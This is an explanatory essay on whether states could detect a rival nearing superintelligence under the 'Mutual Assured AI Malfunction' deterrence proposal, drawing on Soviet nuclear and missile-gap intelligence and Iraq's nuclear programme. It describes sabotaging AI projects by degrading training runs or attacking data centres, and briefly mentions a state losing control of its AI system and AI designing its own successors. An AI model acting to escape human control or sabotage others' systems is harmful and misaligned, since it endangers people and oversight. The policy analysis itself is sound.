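# How well could states detect a rival nearing dangerous AI capability?

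## What deterrence by sabotage requires a state to know

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put it forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, so a government that adopted MAIM would have to judge, from outside and usually against the owner's wishes, how close a foreign project was to building the first one. Intelligence services have made similar judgments about nuclear weapons programs since the 1940s, with mixed results, even though they knew after 1945 what a finished bomb was.

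### From fear to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of deterrence by sabotage, worry less about any single weapon than about the pace of invention. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Promises of peaceful use would not settle the matter. In their example, American assurances would not reassure Russia. The leading state might also lose control of its own system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

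A lead in AI does not obviously amount to dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the scheme, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months might become too wide to close if the leading project sped up enough by reaching "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages are arguably visible already in how heavily AI companies rely on coding agents, though it regards the future course of AI as highly uncertain.

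A state that accepts all this has a reason to stop the rival before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder from quiet, narrow measures to open and destructive ones. The state first spies on the project to learn what it could attack. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) so that the model performs worse than intended. Above that are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical strikes on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the rival chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who doubts that mild measures will work test them before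 trying harsher ones.

If deterrence by sabotage works, states seldom escalate very far, because a government that expects others to wreck its bid for dominance holds back or accepts inspections to show that it is making no such bid.

Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower threatened retaliation and kept enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival has harmed anyone, because of what it expects the rival to become able to do. (The wording used by MAIM's proponents is not always consistent. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their op-ed for TIME, says that a destabilising project should "provoke retaliation", although the project itself would be the only provocation.) Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objects to the nuclear parallel in *Promoting Stability on the Path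 to Superintelligence*, arguing that Cold War stability rested on the futility of striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. The difference matters greatly to an intelligence service, because a government that plans to retaliate can wait until the warheads have landed and still carry out its threat, while one that plans to act preventively must correctly judge beforehand what its rival will become able to do.

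It is uncertain whether any government would go through with sabotage. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if it were clear that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The quality of the evidence therefore affects whether a state would attack, as well as what it would target. Security services are at least paying attention. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

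### Four separate judgements

A state that threatens sabotage has to judge whether a dangerous project exists, how far along it is, how fast it is moving, and what its owner intends. Good evidence for judging one of these can be almost useless for judging another.

A state that relies on sabotage for deterrence must know whether a dangerous project exists. Satellites can find a frontier data centre because it is a very large building, but finding one doesn't establish that it houses a dangerous project, since chips that train a new model can also answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell these uses apart, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. The number of laboratories makes detection harder. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), counts at least a dozen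 developing frontier models in the United States alone.

Progress is harder to gauge. A nuclear analyst can estimate how much weapon-grade material a country holds and compare it with the amount one bomb needs. Nobody knows the corresponding quantity for superintelligence, or whether there is one. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. According to Abecassis, even the developers have not been able to predict how good their next model would be at finding flaws in software.

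How long a government can safely watch a rival's project before acting depends on how fast the project advances. A project that looks two years from its goal at today's pace might be two months away once AI takes over the research, so even an accurate estimate of its position can become outdated. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months to years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would move too fast for any response.

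To deter by sabotage, a state needs some view of its rival's intentions, even if it would trust no rival with superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to punish an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and an observer cannot recognise such a bid without some idea of what the project's owner is trying to do. The owner is usually a private company. It may want automated research in order to beat a commercial competitor, while its government has not yet decided how to use the result. In that case, there is no settled national intention for a spy to discover.

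### Where a state could draw the line

A red line is an explicit or implied point at which a state would act against a rival's project. Abecassis sets three conditions for a good one. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing it, the state must be able to monitor it, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about where it lies. Proposed red lines for AI tend to meet one of these conditions at the expense of another.

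Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the line at automated AI research itself, which they describe as a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI entirely on their own. To detect this, an observer would need to know whether staff or AI systems choose a company's experiments, write the code and judge the results, and how much of the company's computing power goes to automated research. None of this is visible from outside the building. Automated research may also have no clear starting date. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, and Abecassis expects this help to grow smoothly. If it does, a project could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The line is also about as close to the danger as a line can be, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

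A limit on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, would be easier to monitor. A state could draw its line at a certain stock of advanced chips, at their concentration in data centres, or earlier, at the factories that make them. Observers would look for chip purchases, construction, power lines and waste heat. Abecassis prefers lines of this kind because states could monitor them in practice, while accepting that they would hold back advanced AI in general and delay its benefits. But the number of chips a project has is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A chip count gives an upper limit on how much the project can compute, but doesn't show what it is computing or how well its algorithms use each chip. If the line were instead a limit on the size of a single training run, observers would also have to know how the owner divides its chips between tasks,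 and for how long.

Measured capability would track the danger most directly. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues single out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Someone would have to test the rival's best model for these abilities or obtain the company's own test results. Outsiders can test a published model, most thoroughly when it has open weights, meaning that the developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to run. For an unreleased model, they would need a spy, a hacker or an inspector. Test results also go out of date, because developers keep improving a model after its main training by training it further and giving it software that lets it act as an agent. Abecassis notes that developers cannot fully predict these gains. Abilities also develop together, so a model built to be the best programmer will probably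 also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that.

Inspections would help states monitor all of these lines, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on states noticing when a rival crosses a line, which depends on the inspections that the threat was meant to secure.

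AI researchers are divided on red lines for automated research. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Another, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

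Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about how threats influence the state being threatened, but it is less helpful to the state making the threat, which must still decide privately what evidence would move it to act, and then recognise that evidence when it arrives. A change in a company's research methods would be harder to notice than a destroyed power grid.

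### How agencies reach an estimate

*What is Intelligence?*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists six basic sources: intercepted signals, imagery, measurements of physical signatures, human sources, openly published material, and geospatial analysis, which ties the rest to locations. A signature is a trace of an activity that an observer can measure, such as heat, power use, purchases or fallout. For an AI project, satellite pictures and heat readings would provide the best evidence of its existence and scale. Papers, job advertisements and published models give some idea of its progress. Information about its purpose and unreleased work would have to come mainly from intercepted messages and from insiders, who may be out of date, lying, or mistaken about decisions made above them.

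Analysts then have to turn this into a judgement that a president can use. The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a question, often with confidence levels and dissents. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) define "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45%, "likely" as 55 to 80%, and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' grasp of the subject. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but the two must still be consistent, as the National Intelligence University illustrates with two invented countries. An analyst can write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and, separately, express moderate confidence in that judgement. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost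 certain and then express low confidence, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty.

Doubt accumulates over the four judgements. Suppose analysts think it 80% probable, the top of the "likely" band, that a rival has a dangerous project. Suppose they also think it 80% probable that the project is close, that it is accelerating, and that its owner means to use it for dominance, with each probability assuming the earlier judgements are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which falls in the "unlikely" band. With 95% at every step, the chance is 81%, barely "very likely". A government might act without being sure of all four, and the MAIM argument gives it some reason to disregard intention, but it would then be acting on only part of the case.

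The standards also require analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and assess plausible alternative explanations. In an AI estimate, analysts would need to do this for the assumption that more chips mean a more capable model.

Intelligence agencies assess what a state could do (its capability) separately from what its leaders mean to do (their intention). The scope note of the November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran describes the estimate's ten-year outlook as more appropriate for estimating capabilities than intentions. The usual reasoning is that factories take years to build, while leaders can change their minds quickly. The point about factories applies less to AI, because a better training method can raise a project's capability without any new buildings.

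### Misses and false alarms

A state misses a dangerous project when it fails to see it or judges it further off than it is. A false alarm is judging a project dangerous or close when it is absent, harmless or far off. In Arnold's example of a miss, American agencies might learn too late that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model architecture. In the example of a false alarm, they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

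For any given quality of evidence, a state can miss fewer dangerous projects only by accepting more false alarms, and the reverse. A state might watch 20 large AI sites, one of which is dangerous. If its analysts flag a dangerous site 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, they would flag on average 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones. About two in three warnings would be false, and the share would be higher if dangerous sites were rarer. The analysts could reduce false warnings by requiring stronger evidence, but they would then miss the dangerous site more often.

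Analysts disagree about how well states would do in practice. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are visible enough, because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can get at their information. Arnold considers observation the scheme's critical weakness, arguing that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress and that the speed of advances, the number of laboratories and the provocation of spying itself make matters worse. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Size and heat are good evidence of a facility's existence and scale, which Arnold does not contest. Hendrycks and Khoja's case that states could also judge progress and intentions has to rely on lax security, an advantage that lasts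 only until companies fix it. That advantage may also favour China, since Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Both sides agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this to the race for superintelligence and say that states would face it with or without MAIM.

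## The Soviet Union, 1942–1961: a bomb sooner and missiles later than forecast

Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American atomic bomb projects years before the first bomb was ready. American analysts later had to judge the Soviet bomb project from outside, and they thought it would most probably take until 1953, almost four years longer than it did. A decade after that, they forecast a Soviet intercontinental missile force many times larger than the one that existed.

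### How Moscow learned of the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union's first clues came from published material. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, traces Soviet awareness of how far American and German nuclear work had advanced to a 1940 article in the New York Times. The physicist Georgy Flerov later noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had started a secret project, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

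Flerov's reasoning was good, though less conclusive than it looks in hindsight. Scientists had discovered only in 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, and they were unlikely to have lost interest so soon. But papers can also stop appearing because physicists have left for other war work, as had happened in the Soviet Union in 1941. And Flerov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. He wrote first to Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised his research, enclosing calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

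Spies supplied much stronger evidence. In September 1941 an agent in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged a bomb feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, believed the reports were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into a costly dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*.

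Stalin approved a bomb programme in 1942, while German armies were still advancing into the country, but kept it small. He put Kurchatov in charge and let him read the intelligence from Britain, but did not let him share it with the other scientists. Kurchatov later wrote to Beria to plead for more support.

The best information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and worked at its Los Alamos laboratory from 1944. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers his reports almost certainly the most useful that the Soviets received from its wartime staff. They covered implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by using surrounding explosives to squeeze its core. In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. Kurchatov's deputy, Yulii Khariton, and his colleagues still checked everything themselves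 because they couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the first Soviet test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Moscow had excellent evidence of a bomb project from late 1941 but did not order a crash programme of its own until August 1945, after Hiroshima. The war explains much of the delay, and so does distrust. An agent's report can be planted, and Beria had no independent way of checking what he read. A government hoping to deter a rival by sabotage would have the same difficulty checking reports from a source inside the rival's AI company.

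### A forecast built on uranium

American analysts had no spy like Fuchs inside the Soviet program. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates, whose nuclear specialists had mostly come from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to track Soviet work through published papers. But open discussion of nuclear research in the Soviet Union had stopped when war broke out, and by March 1948 CIA field reports contained complaints that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country.

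| Forecast made | By | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA's estimates office | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA's estimates office | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | None given | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of US agencies | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
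| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 | |

The American forecasts became "more precise but less accurate", as Steury puts it. The vague range of 1946 was closer to the truth than the single most probable date that replaced it. The British did better with much the same reasoning about uranium. Outside the intelligence agencies, many Western soldiers and politicians in 1945 thought the Soviet Union was backward and would need many years to build a bomb, while scientists who had met their Soviet counterparts before the war often expected one sooner. After the Soviet test, RAND reviewed Soviet scientists' publications and concluded, as TIME reported, that "we should perhaps have been surprised that it took them so long".

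The Soviet Union's uranium supply seemed to be something the analysts could measure. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2%. Britain and the United States bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium, and the analysts assumed these measures were working. They used pre-war geological surveys to calculate how much uranium the Soviet Union could have, and from that how large a bomb programme it could run.

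The surveys were out of date. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that were poor by American standards but usable. Western agencies had no direct evidence of these mines, though they knew that a German mining expert was prospecting for uranium near Tashkent. They also had strong indirect evidence that the Soviet Union was processing far more uranium than the surveys allowed for.

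It came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms a day of distilled calcium, which manufacturers could use to separate uranium metal from its ore. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, at a time when the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of such purity. Wartime aerial photographs of the works supported the engineer's production figures. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of the calcium leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was making uranium metal. (Western intelligence had located the team partly by intercepting its letters home, one of which carried an Elektrostal postmark.)

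Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, they acknowledged that this suggested the Soviets were building two plutonium-producing reactors, but objected that the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They set aside the calcium evidence from a well-placed source in favor of a reserve estimate based on old surveys. Over the following months, the forecast moved later even as the evidence from Bitterfeld improved.

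In the same report's worst case, the Soviet Union had just started a small experimental reactor in June 1947, like the one the Americans started in December 1942, and would now progress at the American pace. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, so the Soviets could test a bomb in January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit". In fact, Kurchatov's experimental reactor had been running since December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949, one month before the actual test. Steury faults the analysts for using American experience as a timetable, and they did ignore the help the Soviets had from spies and from knowing that a bomb would work. But the American pace was about right in this case, perhaps because wartime damage and poor ore cancelled out the Soviet advantages. The analysts' larger mistakes were to assume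 the reactor started six months later than it did and to treat the resulting date as an extreme possibility.

Some of the secret reporting was also misleadingly reassuring. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the atomic project's lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The memorandum, published by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, calls completion of a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Stalin may well have been impatient, but he could have responded by ordering the project to go faster.

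State Department cover notes describe the July 1949 estimate as the first in which reliable intelligence backed up "educated guesses". The agencies had proof that the Soviets were making heavy water on a large scale and signs that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons, and the committee had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The signs of an extraction plant suggested a faster route, so the committee allowed for mid-1950.

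The Soviets were using graphite, and their first production reactor had been running since June 1948, a year before the estimate. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a 1951 working paper showing that the agency knew about the heavy water but did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite. The analysts' evidence was good but covered only the slower route. Arneson, the official who signed the cover notes, added that the estimates deliberately erred on the side of safety and assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, the earliest date they gave was about ten months late.

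The notes were also unreliable on uranium. They put annual Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide, mostly from Germany and Czechoslovakia, and predicted that the Saxon deposits would run out in about a year. East German mines kept producing uranium until 1990.

### Proof from fallout

The United States did not anticipate the test, but it had prepared to detect one. In September 1947 General Eisenhower made the Army Air Force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear activity, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft carrying filters were routinely sampling the air over the northern Pacific. On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111.

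Hillenkoetter's first report to Truman, dated 9 September and quoted by Foreign Policy, mentioned only "an abnormal radio-active contamination". More flights followed. The Navy examined rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington, and Britain sent up aircraft after an American warning that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have come too late. Chemists at the contractor Tracerlab and at Los Alamos studied the debris separately and agreed that it came from recent nuclear fission. Air Force scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the news on 23 September.

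This detection was impressive, and Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have remained secret without the monitoring system. But the system relied on a signature that a bomb produces only when it explodes, so the evidence would have come too late for a government that had meant to stop the Soviet bomb by sabotage. Air sampling was also poorly connected to the analysis of Soviet progress. On 20 September, more than two weeks after filters first picked up radioactivity, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

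Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been off by only "a few months". This was true of the earliest possible date, mid-1950, but committee members also had the most probable date, mid-1953, in front of them. One senator called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), dated 25 October, likewise compares the test only with the mid-1950 date. Forecasters who give both an earliest and a most probable date can later claim to have been nearly right if either proves close, but policymakers still have to decide which date to plan around.

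After underestimating the Soviets, American officials soon overestimated them. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Advocates of an American hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing one, since they had tested an atomic bomb so early. Truman approved the project in January 1950. The United States had no information at the time about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb, and the main Soviet design would never have worked.

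### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, in August 1957. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets were deploying, and they had little evidence. Radar and radio intercepts picked up test flights. U-2 spy planes photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, but they covered only part of the country, and their flights over Soviet territory ended when air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. By then nobody had confirmed an operational ICBM site away from the test range.

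So the analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders would probably want. The National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 projected 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a figure. For mid-1963 the CIA expected about 400 missiles, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

These differences matched the services' interests fairly closely. The Air Force would operate the ICBMs that America built in response, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The services may still have been honest. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground, which was a reasonable fear, and the evidence was too thin to prove them wrong. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting in November 1959 that one factory had produced 250 rockets with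 hydrogen warheads in a year.

The R-7 was a poor weapon. It used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled and ready for long. Each launch pad was enormous and expensive, and needed a railway. The Soviets built four operational pads at Plesetsk, in the north, and could also have fired missiles from the test range. While they waited for a better ICBM, they deployed hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe. An analyst could therefore have judged Soviet industrial capacity correctly and still have been far off on the number of ICBMs.

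In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights put together. The early pictures were coarse, but analysts knew from Tyuratam what an R-7 pad looked like and could search for others along the railways. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers. By September, after studying photographs from several more missions, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had begun spying for Britain and the United States that spring, also reported that the missile force was small.

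With Corona's photographs, finding no missile sites became evidence against a large force. Suppose a large force occupied 20 sites, and satellites had photographed a random half of the places where a site could be. The chance of missing all 20 would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. For a force at only two sites, the chance of missing both would be one in four. Analysts could therefore rule out hundreds of missiles well before they could rule out a few. A state trying to rule out a single hidden AI project would face the harder problem, even if its analysts could recognise the building in satellite photographs.

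By the time the estimate came down, belief in a missile gap had affected American arms building. The Eisenhower administration had sped up its missile programmes after Sputnik. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that he saw no gap, and the White House disowned the remark after it caused an uproar.

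The United States kept building missiles after it corrected its estimate, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. It is hard to say how many of them resulted from the earlier overestimate, since both programmes had begun under Eisenhower and the Air Force wanted still more missiles after September 1961. But the overestimate made a large force much easier to justify, and the country had committed to many of the missiles before it learned how few the Soviets had.

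### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

In both cases analysts knew too little about what the Soviets were doing, so they relied on calculations of what the Soviets could do. Their date for the bomb was too late because they assumed a shortage of good uranium ore. They knew of no comparable shortage for missiles, and a large industrial country that had already flown an ICBM could plainly build a great many. They also missed decisions that mattered more than the industrial limits. Stalin was willing to accept almost any sacrifice to get a bomb from poor ore, and Khrushchev decided against building the R-7 in quantity.

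Earlier surprises also influenced the missile forecasts. In 1948 the CIA was preoccupied with Berlin and a possible communist election victory in Italy. Of the roughly 80 estimates its estimates office produced between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. After the 1949 bomb test and Sputnik, no official wanted to be responsible for another miss, and a high missile forecast was less risky for them than a low one.

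Soviet secrecy made both mistakes easier. In 1949 Stalin wanted to hide the successful bomb test because news of it might push the United States to build weapons faster. Ten years later Khrushchev had very few missiles and needed secrecy so that Americans would believe he had many.

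## Iraq, 1981–2003: one programme missed, another imagined

American agencies misjudged Iraq's nuclear weapons programme twice. They missed most of it before the Gulf War of 1991. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had restarted it, although Iraq had abandoned it in 1991 and never resumed it. An Israeli air raid in 1981 contributed to the first mistake, which in turn contributed a good deal to the second.

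### Bombing Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor, Osirak, from France. It could produce some plutonium, and Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Bennett Ramberg recounts Israel's response in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israel tried diplomacy, then sabotage. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor's core was awaiting shipment. Assassins, presumably Israeli, also killed three scientists working on the project. When none of this stopped the work, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. Israel's steps were much the same as those Hendrycks and colleagues describe for AI, except that theirs include cyberattacks.

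Everyone involved knew where Osirak was, who was building it and what type of reactor it was, but they disagreed widely about how much plutonium it could make. Dan Reiter collects the estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The last column below is based on 5 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, Reiter's figure for the most sophisticated design.

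| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, puts the figure at 25 kilograms. The estimates differ partly because people made different guesses about what Iraq could do without being caught. The CIA thought that Iraq could raise output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but that it would be hard to hide the blanket's construction from the French or from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. At an Israeli cabinet meeting in October 1980, the head of military intelligence and the deputy prime minister questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb at all, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin overrode them.

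Reiter argues that Iraq could not have cheated undetected. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and would have used up extra fuel that France supplied and could withhold. Critics such as Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, trusted inspections less. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and it could have used a wartime blackout to blind the cameras. Reiter's argument is more convincing than the critics' for the 1980s, but Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989.

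Iraq's actions after the raid are clearer than what it would have done without one. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," Jafar told Saddam. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their new buildings and to block heat that might reveal them.

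*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed, and forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Defenders of the raid stress the delay. Tamsett argues that switching from plutonium to enriched uranium gave Iraq problems it could not solve, and that its failure to produce a bomb by 1991 proves the raid worked. Reiter replies that inspectors would have kept Iraq from getting the plutonium anyway, and that Iraq's scientists had not finished designing a bomb that could use either material.

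Much of the evidence about Iraq's plans before Israel's 1981 raid comes from Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another and may have preferred to remember the bomb programme as a response to attack. But Saddam told aides privately between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, so he might well have started a secret programme eventually even without the raid. The raid probably made it start sooner and grow larger.

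Tamsett and his critics agree that Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after the strike, and did so in secret. Outsiders could no longer watch a reactor staffed with French technicians, and they had no visible site to monitor in its place. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer warns that such strikes can also create a false sense of security abroad. The 2025 strikes on Iran revived that worry. A state that destroys a rival's AI data centre may likewise find the next one harder to detect.

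### A method nobody was looking for

To make a uranium bomb, Iraq had to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to around 90%. It tried several methods at once, including gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and electromagnetic separation. In electromagnetic separation, a machine turns a uranium compound into charged particles and fires them through a vacuum inside a large magnet. The magnet bends their paths, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve into its own collector. The Manhattan Project used this method at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the United States gave it up after the war because it used so much electricity and labour. Much of the technical literature on it had been public for decades.

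Western agencies thought electromagnetic enrichment obsolete and did not look for it. Export controls concentrated on equipment for centrifuges and other modern methods, but an electromagnetic plant needs magnets, vacuum pumps and power supplies, which a country can often make itself or buy for ordinary industry. Electricity use should have revealed the plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but its power came through buried cables from a substation kilometres away. Tarmiya also had no security fence of its own, because it stood inside a larger military zone, and without a fence it did not look like a secret plant in satellite photographs.

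In November 1990 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) explains that they based this on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. But unlike their predecessors, who had known what the R-7's launch pads looked like, the agencies didn't know what Iraq's enrichment plants looked like, so not having seen any was much weaker evidence than they thought.

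When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, and described sixteen of them as main facilities. Information from defectors and the right to visit sites in person helped them. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed lorries carrying off parts of the separation machines while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq then admitted to large enrichment programmes, but it withheld much about its centrifuges until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the organiser of the concealment, defected. These discoveries led to stronger international inspection rules. Ramberg notes that the bombing had missed significant parts of the programme, which inspectors then had to destroy.

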